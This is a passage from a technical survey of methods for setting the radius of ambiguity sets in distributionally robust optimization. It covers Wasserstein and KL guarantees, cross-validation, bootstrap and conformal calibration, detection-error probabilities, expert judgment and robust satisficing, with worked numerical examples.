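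Prediction under squared error, where the best prediction is the mean, shows why this radius is small. The true mean becomes optimal when the sample mean is moved onto it, and the smallest change that does this shifts every observation by the same amount. The profile function therefore equals the distance between the sample mean and the true mean, which shrinks like 1/√N in any number of dimensions. For the ten-dimensional cube of the previous section with 1,000 observations, the 95 per cent quantile of this distance is about 0.026, while covering the true distribution requires a radius of at least 0.179.

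A set that admits the right decision does not always give a valid cost bound. Suppose the planner predicts a single exponentially distributed outcome under squared error and uses a type-2 set with this radius. In large samples the bound then holds only about 92 per cent of the time, because the radius accounts for errors in the mean but the expected cost depends on the variance. Gao also points out, in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, that the 1/√N rate of Blanchet and his co-authors applies as N grows with the dimension fixed, whereas planners mostly use robust methods when they have little data relative to the dimension.

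### Finite samples at the 1/√N rate

Gao's own result holds for every sample size and bounds the cost directly. For type-1 sets the argument has three steps.

The first concerns one decision whose cost has steepness L. If the outcome has light enough tails (for some a > 0, the expected value of exp(a‖ξ‖²) is finite), then with probability at least 1 − β

true expected cost ≤ sample mean + L·√(τ·log(1/β)/N),

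where τ measures how widely outcomes spread. The right-hand side is the worst-case cost for a Wasserstein radius of √(τ·log(1/β)/N), by the formula that adds steepness times radius to the sample mean. The dimension matters only through τ. If no two outcomes are more than D apart, τ can be D²/2. For a linear loss on the ten-dimensional cube, with 1,000 observations and β = 0.05, the radius is 0.039.

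The second step extends the bound to a list of K decisions by allowing each a failure probability of β/K, which replaces log(1/β) with log(K/β). A thousand linear losses on the cube need a radius of 0.070, still well under half the radius needed for coverage.

In the third step, Gao replaces an infinite family with a fine grid of decisions. If d parameters describe a decision, the logarithm of the number of grid points grows like d·log N, and the radius becomes roughly √(d·log N/N). Because decisions can fall between grid points, the true cost may exceed the certificate by a remainder of order 1/N. For some problems, such as linear prediction with a Lipschitz loss and bounded coefficients, a finer argument removes d from the radius.

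The assumptions matter in small cases too. In Gao's newsvendor problem, orders are a linear function of observed features. Because demand cannot be negative, the worst-case expected cost can be less than the sample mean plus steepness times radius. Gao repairs the bound by multiplying the radius by the ratio of the larger to the smaller of the two unit costs, for unsold stock and for unmet demand. Unit costs of 1 and 3 would triple the radius.

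Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, remove the remainder for type-2 sets. Their proof starts from a dual form of the worst case, with a penalty λ on each unit of squared distance that probability mass travels. They show that λ stays bounded away from zero, and that sampling errors then act like a small reduction in the radius. With high probability, the worst case over a ball of radius ρ around the sample is therefore at least the worst case over a slightly smaller ball around P. The smaller ball contains P, so the certificate holds with no error term for every decision in the family at once, even though the original ball may not contain P. If ρ is above the minimum, the certificate also covers distributions near P.

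This result requires more conditions. Outcomes must lie in a bounded, closed and convex region, and P must stay away from its edge. The costs must be smooth, with bounded derivatives, and none may be flat everywhere P puts probability. The radius must also stay below about half of a *critical radius*, past which the worst case for some cost in the family is its maximum over all outcomes. For an outcome uniform between 0 and 1 and a cost that rises with it, this happens at a type-2 distance of 0.58, when the opponent can move all the probability to 1.

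These conditions exclude costs with kinks, such as the newsvendor's or those of many neural networks. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) covers such costs. Its guarantees require a closed and bounded outcome space, continuous costs, and a family of costs with finite Dudley's entropy, a measure of the family's richness that grows like √p for a model with p parameters. Le and Malick note that it is unclear whether any dimension-free guarantee exists for families that finitely many parameters cannot describe.

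Their 1/√N rate applies to a bound on the average transport cost, which is how they define the radius. If the cost is distance, this bound is the type-1 radius, which shrinks like 1/√N. If the cost is squared distance, the bound is the square of the type-2 radius, so the type-2 radius shrinks only like N^(−1/4). Fournier and Guillin's coverage radius for type-2 sets shrinks as fast in one to three dimensions, so the advantage over it begins in higher dimensions.

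Le and Malick state their constants explicitly, whereas Azizian and colleagues leave theirs inside order-of-magnitude terms. The stated constants are large. If the largest cost, Dudley's entropy, the critical radius and the lower limit on λ all equal 1, Le and Malick's theorem applies at 95 per cent confidence only above about 2.6 million observations, where the smallest permitted radius is 0.18. The results in both papers justify a radius that shrinks like 1/√N, but a planner with a few hundred observations cannot use them to set its value. Both papers leave a practical procedure for choosing the radius to future work.

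### When disappointment must be exponentially rare

All these bounds hold with a fixed failure probability, such as 5 per cent. In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) instead require the probability of *disappointment*, meaning that the true expected cost exceeds the predicted one, to fall at least as fast as exp(−rN) whatever the true distribution. The sample average does not meet this requirement, because its disappointment probability for a fixed decision approaches one half.

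Van Parys and colleagues allow any continuous function of the decision and the empirical distribution as a predictor, whether or not it involves a worst case or an ambiguity set, and many such predictors pass. Among those that pass, they look for the least conservative, which never predicts a higher cost than any other passing predictor. When the outcome has finitely many possible values, they prove that exactly one exists. It is the worst-case expected cost over the likelihood set, which contains all Q with KL(P̂, Q) ≤ r.

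Sanov's theorem makes this plausible. When P is the true distribution, the probability that a sample looks like some other distribution P′ is about exp(−N·KL(P′, P)). Disappointment can occur only if P lies outside the ball, meaning KL(P̂, P) exceeds r, and the probability of that falls about as fast as exp(−rN). If another method predicted a lower cost than the ball's worst case for some sample P′, the ball around P′ would contain a distribution Q, at a divergence below r, whose cost exceeds that prediction. If Q were the true distribution, samples close to P′ would lead to disappointment, and their probability would fall more slowly than exp(−rN).

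The order of the arguments matters because the reverse set, KL(Q, P̂) ≤ r, excludes any distribution that gives positive probability to an outcome absent from the sample. In the rare-disaster example, a planner who lists the disaster as a possible outcome and uses the likelihood set with r = 0.064 allows it a probability of up to 6.2 per cent after 30 observations without a disaster. The certificate is then 62, above the true cost of 10.

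Under this requirement, the probability that the ball misses P also falls at rate r, so a set just large enough for reliable predictions almost always contains P once N is large. The ratio between the chi-square quantiles for coverage and reliability also shrinks as the allowed failure probability falls. For 20 categories, the quantile with 19 degrees of freedom is 7.8 times the quantile with one degree at a 5 per cent failure probability, but 2.7 times at one in a million.

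Optimality in this sense is a weak guide for small samples because it ignores any factor that grows more slowly than an exponential. Van Parys and colleagues give a finite-sample version of Sanov's theorem that multiplies exp(−rN) by (N + 1)^k for k possible outcomes. With 30 observations and 20 outcomes, bringing this bound down to 5 per cent requires r = 2.39, more than twice the 1.12 obtained by counting the possible samples. The optimality requirement also keeps r fixed as data accumulate. With r = 0.05, the certificate stays about 0.32 standard deviations above the sample mean however many observations arrive, and at 1,000 observations the failure probability is of the order of exp(−50). A planner who needs only 95 per cent reliability would do better to let the radius shrink, as Lam does. Van Parys and colleagues note that Lam's criterion has more than one optimal solution, because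 a ball based on Pearson's divergence also meets it.

### A cost chosen after the data

The faster rates all require the planner to specify the family of losses before seeing the sample. A set that contains the true distribution gives a valid certificate even for a loss chosen afterwards, and the ten-dimensional cube shows what can go wrong without this coverage. After drawing 1,000 observations, a planner could define a new loss as the distance from the outcome to the nearest observation. This loss has steepness 1 and averages zero over the sample, so with the radius of 0.039 that suited one linear loss, the certificate is at most 0.039. The true expected loss is at least 0.179 for every possible sample, so the certificate always fails, even though the radius is correct for any single linear loss named in advance.

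By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, the type-1 Wasserstein distance between P and the sample equals the largest gap between their expected costs over all cost functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1. Bounding the gap for all such functions at once, including those constructed from the sample, therefore requires the dimension-dependent rate.

Few planners would write down a cost function like this one, but ordinary reuse of an ambiguity set raises the same problem. A newsvendor who calibrates a radius for expected loss and later uses the same set to bound the chance of running out has no guarantee that the bound holds. Including both cost functions in the family from the start would have required only a slightly larger radius. On the cube, doubling the list from 1,000 to 2,000 linear cost functions raises the radius only from 0.070 to 0.073. Declaring more cost functions in advance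 adds little to the radius as long as they can be listed. The increase becomes large when the family is very rich, and an optimizer that searches a large enough class of decisions can come close to choosing its cost function after seeing the data.

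## What do cross-validation, bootstrapping and learned radii achieve?

The dimension-free results show how fast a radius may shrink as data accumulate, but they rarely give a number that a planner with a few hundred observations can use. Planners usually fit the radius to data instead. They try several radii, check the resulting decisions on observations not used in the optimization, and keep one radius. Their choice depends on the criterion they check, because a radius tuned for low cost can differ widely from one tuned for a valid certificate.

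### Holdout and k-fold cross-validation

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn describe two ways to search for the radius with the lowest out-of-sample cost. In the *holdout method*, the planner splits the N observations into a training part and a validation part. For each candidate radius, the planner solves the min-max problem on the training part and averages the resulting decision's cost over the validation part. The planner keeps the radius with the lowest average cost, along with the decision and certificate from the training part.

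In *k-fold cross-validation*, the planner divides the data into k parts and runs the holdout method k times, using a different part for validation each time. The planner then averages the k chosen radii and solves the problem once more with that average and all N observations. This takes more computation than a single holdout run but has better statistical properties. The resulting radius is slightly too cautious, because each run trains on fewer than N observations. If the best radius shrinks like 1/√N, five-fold cross-validation gives a radius about 12 per cent too large.

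Validation cost is a poor guide to the certificate, because radii that lead to the same action have the same validation cost. In the example of actions A and B, whose certificates were 10 + ε and 9 + 3ε, every radius below 0.5 leads to B. If B does better on the validation data, validation gives the planner no reason to prefer a radius of 0.4, with a certificate of 10.2, to a radius of zero, with a certificate of 9. For a newsvendor with unbounded demand, the order is the same at every radius, so all radii have the same validation cost. When Guo compared seven candidate radii for such a newsvendor, all seven tied in each of 100 validation comparisons.

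Small samples also make it hard to pick the better decision. Suppose one decision costs 0.5 less than another on average, and the difference between their costs has a standard deviation of 3 across outcomes. A planner who holds out a fifth of 30 observations has six validation points, and the better decision looks better on them only about 66 per cent of the time. Raising that to 95 per cent takes 98 validation points.

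### Low cost and reliability in the portfolio experiments

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn simulated a market of ten assets that share a common market factor. Expected return rises from 3 per cent for the first asset to 30 per cent for the tenth, and risk rises with it. The investor minimizes the expected loss plus ten times the average of the worst 20 per cent of losses. Returns follow a normal distribution, so the true value of this objective has an exact formula for every portfolio. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn solved the problem with samples of 30, 300 and 3,000 observations and averaged the results over 200 simulation runs.

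As the radius grew, out-of-sample cost fell until a *critical radius* and then rose. Reliability, the probability that the certificate holds, climbed steeply towards 1 near the same radius, so cost was still falling when the certificate failed noticeably often and began to rise once it almost always held. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn saw this pattern in all their simulations but could not prove that it must occur.

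Tuning for one aim would serve the other if both always had the same critical radius, but the investor has to estimate that radius from noisy validation costs. With 30 observations and a fifth of them held out, the average of the worst 20 per cent of losses depends almost entirely on the worst of six points. Validation cost also includes no penalty for a certificate that is too low. In the experiments, selecting radii for low cost by holdout or cross-validation reduced reliability.

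### A bootstrap rule for reliability

For an investor who needs the certificate to hold, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use the *bootstrap*, which imitates the drawing of new samples by resampling the old one:

1. Draw N observations from the sample with replacement. About 37 per cent of the original observations will be missing from this resample, and they serve as validation data.
2. For each candidate radius, solve the min-max problem around the resample and record the decision and its certificate.
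3. Average the cost of each decision over the missing observations.
4. After k resamples, choose the smallest radius whose certificate was at least the validation cost in a fraction 1 − β of them.
5. Solve the problem with this radius and all N observations.

The study used 50 resamples, so a 90 per cent target required the certificate to pass in at least 45 of them and a 75 per cent target in at least 38. At both targets, the resulting certificates held more often than required.

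A calculation for one fixed decision suggests that the bootstrap sets larger margins than its reliability target requires. In large samples, a margin of 1.28 standard errors above the sample mean covers the true expected cost 90 per cent of the time. The bootstrap instead compares the mean of a resample with the mean of the observations missing from it. Both means are noisy, and the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(e + 2), or about 2.17, standard errors of the full sample. The 90 per cent rule therefore leads to a margin of 2.78 standard errors, which is enough 99.7 per cent of the time. The 75 per cent rule leads to a margin of 1.46 standard errors, which is enough about 93 per cent of the time. When the planner also uses the sample to choose the decision, the optimizer's curse offsets part of this excess.

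In the portfolio study, the fitted radii shrank at about N^(−1/2), whether the target was cost or reliability. From 30 to 3,000 observations, a radius shrinking at that rate falls by a factor of ten, while a coverage radius for ten assets, which shrinks like N^(−1/10), falls by a factor of 1.6. A radius for reliability can hardly shrink faster than N^(−1/2), because the error in the sample mean of a fixed decision shrinks at that rate. Any margin that shrank faster would become negligible beside this error, and the certificate would hold only about half the time.

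The bootstrap cannot correct for events missing from the sample. In the earlier rare-disaster example, most samples of 30 contain no disaster. Every resample of such a sample has an average cost of zero, so a radius of zero passes every time.

### Trading a little expected cost for much less variance

Junya Gotoh, Michael Jong Kim and Andrew Lim argued in 2021 that the radius should not be tuned on expected cost alone. They studied ambiguity sets based on divergences such as KL and found that a little robustness helps mainly by lowering the variance of out-of-sample cost. The effect on the mean is almost an order of magnitude smaller.

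A small radius can reduce the variance of a plan's cost while barely raising its expected cost. Suppose a firm builds capacity x at a cost of x²/2 and earns xξ, where ξ is normal with mean 1 and variance 1. Its expected cost, x²/2 − x, is lowest at x = 1, where it equals −0.5. Over a KL set of radius r around this distribution, the worst case lowers the mean of ξ by √(2r), so a firm that minimises worst-case expected cost builds 1 − √(2r). With r = 0.005 it builds 0.9. Its expected cost rises to −0.495, which is 1 per cent worse, but the variance of its cost falls from 1 to 0.81. This happens because expected cost is almost flat near x = 1, whereas the variance, x², falls steadily as x does.

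If the firm has to estimate the mean of ξ from N observations, its average out-of-sample cost is −0.5 + r + 1/(2N). A firm that tuned only for expected cost would therefore choose a radius of zero and get no reduction in variance. Gotoh, Kim and Lim warn that tuning for the mean often gives too little robustness, and that setting a 90 per cent confidence level regardless of the data and objective can give far too much.

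A planner can choose the level of robustness from a *robust mean-variance frontier*. They use the bootstrap to estimate the mean and variance of out-of-sample cost at each level, plot one against the other, and pick a point where reducing the variance further would raise the mean too much. The method does not give the probability that a certificate holds, and two planners with the same data can reasonably choose different points. It suits a planner who will make the decision once and cares how much the result may differ from its average.

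### Conformal calibration of a learned radius

*Conformal prediction* uses the ranks of past errors to bound the next one. If 20 errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, the last is equally likely to have any rank among them, so it has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the largest of the other 19. Guo applies this to whole planning problems, or tasks, each with its own sample and true distribution. For each task, a model supplies the nominal distribution, and the error is the Wasserstein distance from it to the true distribution.

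A second model predicts this distance from features of the task, such as the sample size and volatility. On T further tasks, the planner subtracts each predicted distance from the actual one. The radius for a new task is its predicted distance plus the kth smallest of these differences, where k is (T + 1)(1 − β) rounded up. If the tasks are exchangeable, the set contains the new task's true distribution with probability at least 1 − β, and the certificate holds at least as often. This probability is an average over tasks, so the set may miss the true distribution much more often when a task is unusually volatile.

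Guo tested the method on 25,000 simulated newsvendor tasks with five kinds of demand and 20 to 500 observations. Guo also tested it on 4,000 simulated portfolio tasks with five assets and 25 observations. The target was 95 per cent. *Regret* is the true expected cost of the decision minus the lowest possible one.

| Centre and radius | Newsvendor: sets containing the truth | Mean radius | Mean regret | Portfolio: sets containing the truth | Mean radius |
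|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample, bootstrap radius | 91.1% | 6.48 | 0.68 | 0.0% | 0.029 |
| Learned centre, predicted radius | 95.6% | 9.98 | 1.22 | 80.9% | 0.130 |
| Learned centre, conformal radius | 95.5% | 9.96 | 1.22 | 95.3% | 0.138 |
| Learned centre, fixed radius | 99.1% | 26.56 | 1.22 | 100.0% | 1.119 |

In the newsvendor tasks, the predicted radius already met the target, so the conformal step changed it very little. The radius does not affect the order, so regret was the same for all three radii around the learned centre. It was higher than with the bootstrap because of that centre. For individual combinations of demand type and sample size, the conformal sets contained the truth 84.4 to 98.3 per cent of the time.

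Calibration raised coverage in the portfolio tasks from 80.9 to 95.3 per cent. But the certificate held in every task under all four rules, including the bootstrap rule, whose sets never contained the true distribution. Regret was about 0.0033 throughout, with a relative difference of about 0.03 per cent between the conformal and bootstrap rules. The portfolio coverage rates are approximate because Guo had to use a numerical substitute for the exact Wasserstein distance. In ten test cases where the substitute converged, it was off by 25 per cent on average.

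A model could predict the smaller radius required for the certificate instead of the distance to the true distribution. Guo notes that this radius would be less conservative but would depend on the cost function and the available decisions.

### Diagnostic transport

Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, leave the predictive model unchanged and correct the ambiguity set around it. The model predicts the distribution of a one-dimensional outcome in a given context, such as the length of a power cut given the weather. For each past outcome in a calibration sample, the planner finds its probability level in the predicted distribution. If the model is right, these levels spread evenly between 0 and 1. If only 70 per cent of outcomes fell below the model's 90 per cent level, the correction moves the model's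 70 per cent quantile up to its 90 per cent quantile, and shifts the other quantiles by the same rule. The planner applies this map to every distribution in a Wasserstein ball around the prediction.

The map moves the centre of the set and also changes how much of the radius a given movement uses. In an example from the paper, buying z units costs z, each unit of shortage costs 20, and need lies between 0 and 1. The corrected centre puts all probability on a need of 0.8. With a radius of 0.015, an ordinary Wasserstein set leads the planner to buy 1 unit, with a certificate of 1. The map squeezes outcomes together above the centre, so raising the need uses more of the radius in the transported set. The planner then buys 0.9 units, with a certificate of 0.96.

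Zhou and colleagues prove that the transported set contains the whole true distribution for the given context with probability at least 1 − α if the radius is

ε = range of outcomes × [r + √(log(4/α)/(2m))].

Here m is the number of scenarios drawn from the model, and r bounds the error in the estimated calibration curve with probability 1 − α/2. The certificate then also bounds the expected cost in that context. This radius can shrink to zero even when the model has the wrong shape. A planner who refits a model of the wrong shape needs a radius at least as large as the distance between the model's best fit and the true distribution, however much data arrives.

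The term r can be large when few past cases had a similar context. With 40 similar cases and α = 0.1, the paper's bound for a simple local estimate gives an r of at least 0.21. In the paper's simulations, where a shortage costs 20 times as much as a purchase, an ordinary Wasserstein set around the corrected centre leads the planner to buy the maximum at any radius above 5 per cent of the range. Even 1,110 similar cases and 6,400 scenarios give a radius of 5.8 per cent. A bootstrap estimate of r, made by refitting the calibration curve to resampled data, is easier to compute, but Zhou and colleagues do not claim that it guarantees coverage.

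Zhou and colleagues used a different rule in their simulations. They divided 500 validation outcomes into 50 batches of ten and chose the smallest radius on a grid for which the certificate was at least the batch's average realized cost in 45 of the batches. The rule therefore targets the average cost of ten outcomes, which they state is different from covering the expected cost or the distribution.

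The base model was a normal distribution fitted to 1,000 observations, and the calibration sample ranged from 100 to 6,400. With a simple shift in the mean, refitting the model eventually did about as well as correcting it. The corrected sets had lower regret when the true distribution was skewed, had a spread that varied with context, or contained a rare cluster of high outcomes. The transported set's advantage over an ordinary set with the same corrected centre was largest with the rare cluster. All the robust methods used the same batch rule, so these results are evidence for the correction, not the rule.

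Zhou and colleagues also planned for power cuts in Indianapolis over 92 months. They raised the radius when the certificate had covered the average cost in fewer than 90 per cent of cases over the past year, and lowered it when it had covered more. Over most of the period, regret was lower and steadier than with a fixed or refitted model. However, the calibration data overlapped with the training data, violating the theorem's independence assumption.

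### Learning the radius through the decision

*End-to-end* methods train the set directly on the cost of the resulting decisions. An inner problem finds the robust decision for the current set, and an outer problem adjusts the set to lower that decision's cost. Zhou and colleagues cite Ohnemus and co-authors, who train the geometry of a transport-based set this way, and Yeh and co-authors, who train conformal uncertainty sets.

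The outer problem needs different observations from the inner one. Sample-average approximation has the lowest possible cost on its own sample, so a planner who used the same data for both problems would always end at a radius of zero. With separate data, training the radius alone amounts to the holdout method with a finer search. That search can stall. With actions A and B, the cost changes only where the radius crosses 0.5, so a gradient-based search finds a slope of zero everywhere else. Training for cost also doesn't guarantee coverage, so any probability claim requires further calibration on fresh data. The learned radius fits only the cost function used in training.

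In *Inverse conformal risk control*, the planner fixes a radius and estimates how often its certificate fails, rather than fixing a 95 per cent target and solving for the radius. If the certificate fails in f of n exchangeable calibration cases, the estimate is (f + 1)/(n + 1). For example, five failures in 50 cases give an estimate of 11.8 per cent. Averaged over calibration samples, the estimate is at least the probability of failure in the next case, because the formula counts that unseen case as a failure. The planner can choose a radius by comparing the estimates at several radii with the cost of the decision at each. The guarantee holds for any radius fixed in advance, but not necessarily for one chosen after seeing the estimates.

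### How many data a 95 per cent claim needs

A bound can be calibrated to cover the next outcome, the average of a batch, the expected cost or the whole distribution. For the decision that costs 1,000 with probability 1 per cent, a bound of zero covers the next outcome 99 per cent of the time and the average of ten outcomes 90.4 per cent of the time, which meets a 90 per cent target for the batch. But the bound is below the expected cost of 10.

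A guarantee that covers only the next outcome requires the least data. The largest of 19 past costs is a 95 per cent bound on the next cost. With fewer than 19, conformal prediction gives no finite bound at that level. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* calls this guarantee *marginal*, because it holds on average over calibration samples. If costs are continuous, then in 38 per cent of samples the largest of the 19 covers less than 95 per cent of future outcomes. A *calibration-conditional* guarantee limits how often this happens, and keeping it to 5 per cent of samples takes 59 past costs.

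| Share of cases to cover | Calibration cases for a marginal guarantee | Calibration cases for 95 per cent confidence in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |

These are minimum numbers, and they allow no failures among the calibration cases behind the confidence claim. A conformal bound must also be one of the observed costs, so it can jump far up where observations are sparse. The same paper notes that a Wasserstein radius can avoid that jump by adding a chosen amount to the quantile, but a certified radius depends on properties of the unknown distribution.

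When the claim concerns batches of ten, 59 cases require 590 outcomes. The 50 batches of Zhou and colleagues give a rough check of a 90 per cent target. A radius that truly covers 85 per cent of batches has a 22 per cent chance of covering at least 45 of the 50, and one that covers 80 per cent has a chance of about 5 per cent.

The planner can bound the expected cost by applying Hoeffding's inequality to validation data not used to choose the decision or the radius. If costs lie between 0 and D, the margin at 95 per cent confidence is D·√(log(20)/(2n)) for n validation points. A margin of a tenth of the range requires 150 points. In the disaster example, this margin is 100 on an expected cost of 10, and reducing it to 10 requires about 15,000 points.

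Conformal calibration needs at least 19 comparable datasets to give a finite radius that covers the whole distribution at the 95 per cent level, because each dataset supplies only one past Wasserstein error, however many observations it contains. Guo had too few datasets when using real stock and bond returns. The history provided 12 calibration tasks, but the 95 per cent radius required the 13th smallest error, so it was infinite.

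The planner can compute the Wasserstein error in simulated tasks, where the true distribution is known, but not with real data. Guo instead used the distance from the nominal distribution to the next 21 days of returns. Such a short block is a noisy sample that lies, on average, at least as far from the nominal distribution as the true distribution does, so part of the resulting radius covers only the noise in the block. If this distance falls below the true error with probability γ, the guarantee drops from 1 − β to 1 − β − γ.

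Each of Guo's tasks used 126 trading days to build the nominal distribution and 21 to measure the error. Nineteen non-overlapping tasks of this length would require about eleven years of daily returns. The guarantee would also require the first year's task to be exchangeable with the investor's current task, which is doubtful for financial markets over such a period.

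## How is a radius set by judgment when data cannot settle it?

A radius fitted to data accounts only for errors that appear in the data, so it fails when the sample contains no disasters. Past data also helps little when the fitted model has the wrong shape in a region with no observations yet, or when next year's market will differ from the one that produced the sample. In these cases, someone has to set the radius by judgment.

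### Models the data could not tell apart

Economists faced this problem when studying investors who distrust their own forecasting models. In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003) argue that such an investor should guard against alternatives that are hard to distinguish from the nominal model and ignore those that the available data would already have ruled out. They measure this difficulty with a *detection-error probability*. A statistician receives n observations, which come from the nominal model or the worst-case model with equal chance, and picks the model that makes them more likely. The detection-error probability is the chance of picking the wrong one. It is 50 per cent when the models are identical and falls towards zero as they become more different. The planner chooses the largest KL radius that keeps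 this probability above a threshold, such as 10 per cent.

Suppose that under the nominal model outcomes are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that cost rises in proportion to the outcome. The worst case in a KL set is then a normal distribution with the same spread and its mean shifted by δ. The statistician names the shifted model when the sample mean exceeds δ/2. Since the sample mean has a standard deviation of 1/√n, the error probability is Φ(−δ√n/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The KL divergence between the two models is δ²/2. If z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p, an error probability of p corresponds to

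δ = 2z/√n and r = 2z²/n.

For 30 observations:

| Detection-error probability | Mean shift δ | KL radius r | Highest probability the set allows for an event with nominal probability 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.31 | 0.047 | 5% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.109 | 8% |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.180 | 11% |

With 100 observations, the radii are 30 per cent as large.

The shift equals 2z standard errors of the mean, so these radii can be compared with the earlier ones. A detection-error threshold of 20 per cent gives a margin of 1.68 standard errors. For one decision fixed in advance and a nominal model centred on the sample mean, the certificate then holds about 95 per cent of the time. Lam's radius based on one degree of freedom corresponds to a detection-error probability of 16 per cent at every sample size. The coverage radius for 20 categories corresponds to 0.3 per cent, so a statistician would almost never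 mistake a normal model shifted that far for the nominal one.

For more complicated models, the planner can simulate many histories from each model and count how often the likelihood comparison picks the wrong one. *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* (2015) does this with histories of 74 observations. Okubo's *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions* shows how to compute the exact error probability when errors are independent and normal. Anderson and colleagues also use an upper bound on the error probability, which in the normal example is ½·exp(−nr/4). The bound is loose, and setting it to 10 per cent gives a radius almost twice as large as the exact formula does.

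Anderson and colleagues used detection errors to judge how much of the reward for holding risky assets could come from fear of a wrong model. In their theory, a worst-case shift of 0.1 standard deviations per quarter adds 0.1 to the expected return per unit of risk. With 200 quarters of data, the detection-error probability, which is the chance of picking the wrong model, is 24 per cent for a shift of 0.1, 7.9 per cent for 0.2 and 0.2 per cent for 0.4. The reward observed in markets is about 0.25 per quarter. For fear alone to explain all of it, investors would have to worry about a model with a detection-error probability of only about 4 per cent. Anderson and colleagues conclude that plausible fears account for a substantial part of the reward, but not all of it.

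They controlled caution with a penalty on KL divergence instead of a fixed radius. When they made consumption growth more persistent, the same penalty led to a worst case that was easier to detect, so they recommended resetting the penalty for each problem. Hansen and Sargent's later work, including *Robustness and Ambiguity in Continuous Time* (2011), extends the calibration to decision makers who are also unsure about hidden states and parameters.

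### What detection errors leave out

Statistical theory doesn't determine whether the threshold should be 5 or 20 per cent. The threshold also doesn't depend on the stakes, so a planner gets the same radius whether a mistake would cost a day's profit or the whole firm. Anderson and colleagues call detection probabilities "only one way to discipline robustness" and suggest looking at utility losses as well. They also describe their test as deliberately simple, because it compares only two models, treats them as equally likely beforehand and weights both kinds of error equally.

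Detection error probabilities are especially useful for rare events. Suppose the nominal model gives a disaster a probability of 0.1 per cent and the alternative gives it 3 per cent. A statistician who has 30 observations and chooses the alternative if at least one disaster occurs is wrong 22 per cent of the time. The planner therefore has a reason to guard against a disaster rate 30 times the nominal one, even though the sample contains no disaster. The KL divergence of this alternative is 0.073, whereas the normal formula gives 0.041 for the same error probability, so the planner should compute detection errors for the actual worst case instead of relying on the normal formula.

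Wasserstein sets are harder to calibrate this way. In the earlier example with unbounded outcomes, the worst case put a vanishing probability on an enormous outcome. A sample of any fixed size would almost never contain that outcome, so the detection-error probability stays near 50 per cent at every radius and gives no basis for limiting the radius. The method works again if outcomes are bounded. If no outcome can exceed 10 and the whole sample is at −5, a radius of 0.5 lets the opponent move one thirtieth of the probability to 10. With 30 observations, the statistician then chooses the wrong distribution 18 per cent of the time.

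Past data contain no evidence of a change that begins tomorrow, so detection errors do not measure it. The KL radius still shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so a planner with a very long record would have almost no protection against change.

### Asking experts

For changes without precedent, the planner can ask people who know the field. An expert who can bound the mean and spread of demand has already described a moment set, like the one Scarf used. To set a radius, the planner writes each scenario the expert considers possible as a distribution, measures its distance from the nominal distribution and takes the largest. (Experts can also supply a prior for transition probabilities or a rate of drift.)

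Suppose nominal daily demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and the expert accepts four scenarios.

| Scenario | Wasserstein distance | KL(scenario, nominal) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean demand rises to 110 | 10 | 0.125 |
| The standard deviation rises to 30 | 8.0 | 0.22 |
| Demand exceeds 150 one day in ten | 1.5 | 0.19 |
| Demand is exactly 500 with probability 2% | 8.0 | infinite |

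Many distributions fit the third scenario, and the table gives the distance to the nearest one. Which scenario is farthest depends on the distance used. A Wasserstein set large enough to include the mean shift contains all four scenarios, but no KL set contains the spike at 500. The Wasserstein set of radius 10 also contains distributions that the expert never considered, such as one with a 1 per cent chance that demand is 1,100. It is therefore worth solving the problem and asking the expert whether the worst-case distribution for the chosen plan is believable.

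Experts' ranges tend to be too narrow. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration*, collected more than 13,300 probability distributions for stock market returns from executives over ten years. The realized return fell within the executives' 80 per cent intervals only 36 per cent of the time. If forecast errors were normal and centred on zero, the intervals would have needed to be 2.7 times as wide to reach 80 per cent. Those years included the financial crisis, but according to McGraw Hill's *Overconfident CFOs*, a textbook case on the study, the executives also substantially underestimated the range of returns in calmer periods. Miscalibration was worst when uncertainty was high. Executives who were miscalibrated about the market were similarly miscalibrated about their own firms, so unfamiliarity with the subject doesn't fully explain the problem.

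In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Bendavid and colleagues followed individual chief financial officers through 14,800 forecasts over 12 years. The officers' central forecasts were unbiased, but their intervals were far too narrow and widened considerably after a return fell outside them. According to Benefits Canada's report on the study, the officers expected an average standard deviation of 5.5 per cent, compared with 17.1 per cent for realized returns. If both distributions were normal with the same mean, a set centred on the officers' distribution would need a KL radius of 3.2 to include the realized one. In the example with 20 categories, a KL radius of 0.5 was already very permissive.

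These surveys are indirect evidence about radii, because they test intervals for one kind of outcome rather than the limits of an ambiguity set. They still give a reason to widen an expert's range before measuring distances. If the expert has a record of past forecasts, the planner can estimate the widening factor from it. Otherwise, the planner has to choose the factor by judgment too.

### Setting a target cost

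Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, drop the radius. The planner instead states a target τ, the highest expected cost that would be acceptable. The method then looks for the decision x with the smallest k such that, for every distribution Q,

C(x, Q) − τ ≤ k × (distance from Q to P̂).

The number k, called the *fragility* of the decision, limits how fast expected cost can rise above the target as the distribution moves away from the sample. At Q = P̂ the distance is zero, so a decision qualifies only if its average cost on the sample meets the target. The limit applies to every distribution, but it allows a larger overshoot at greater distances.

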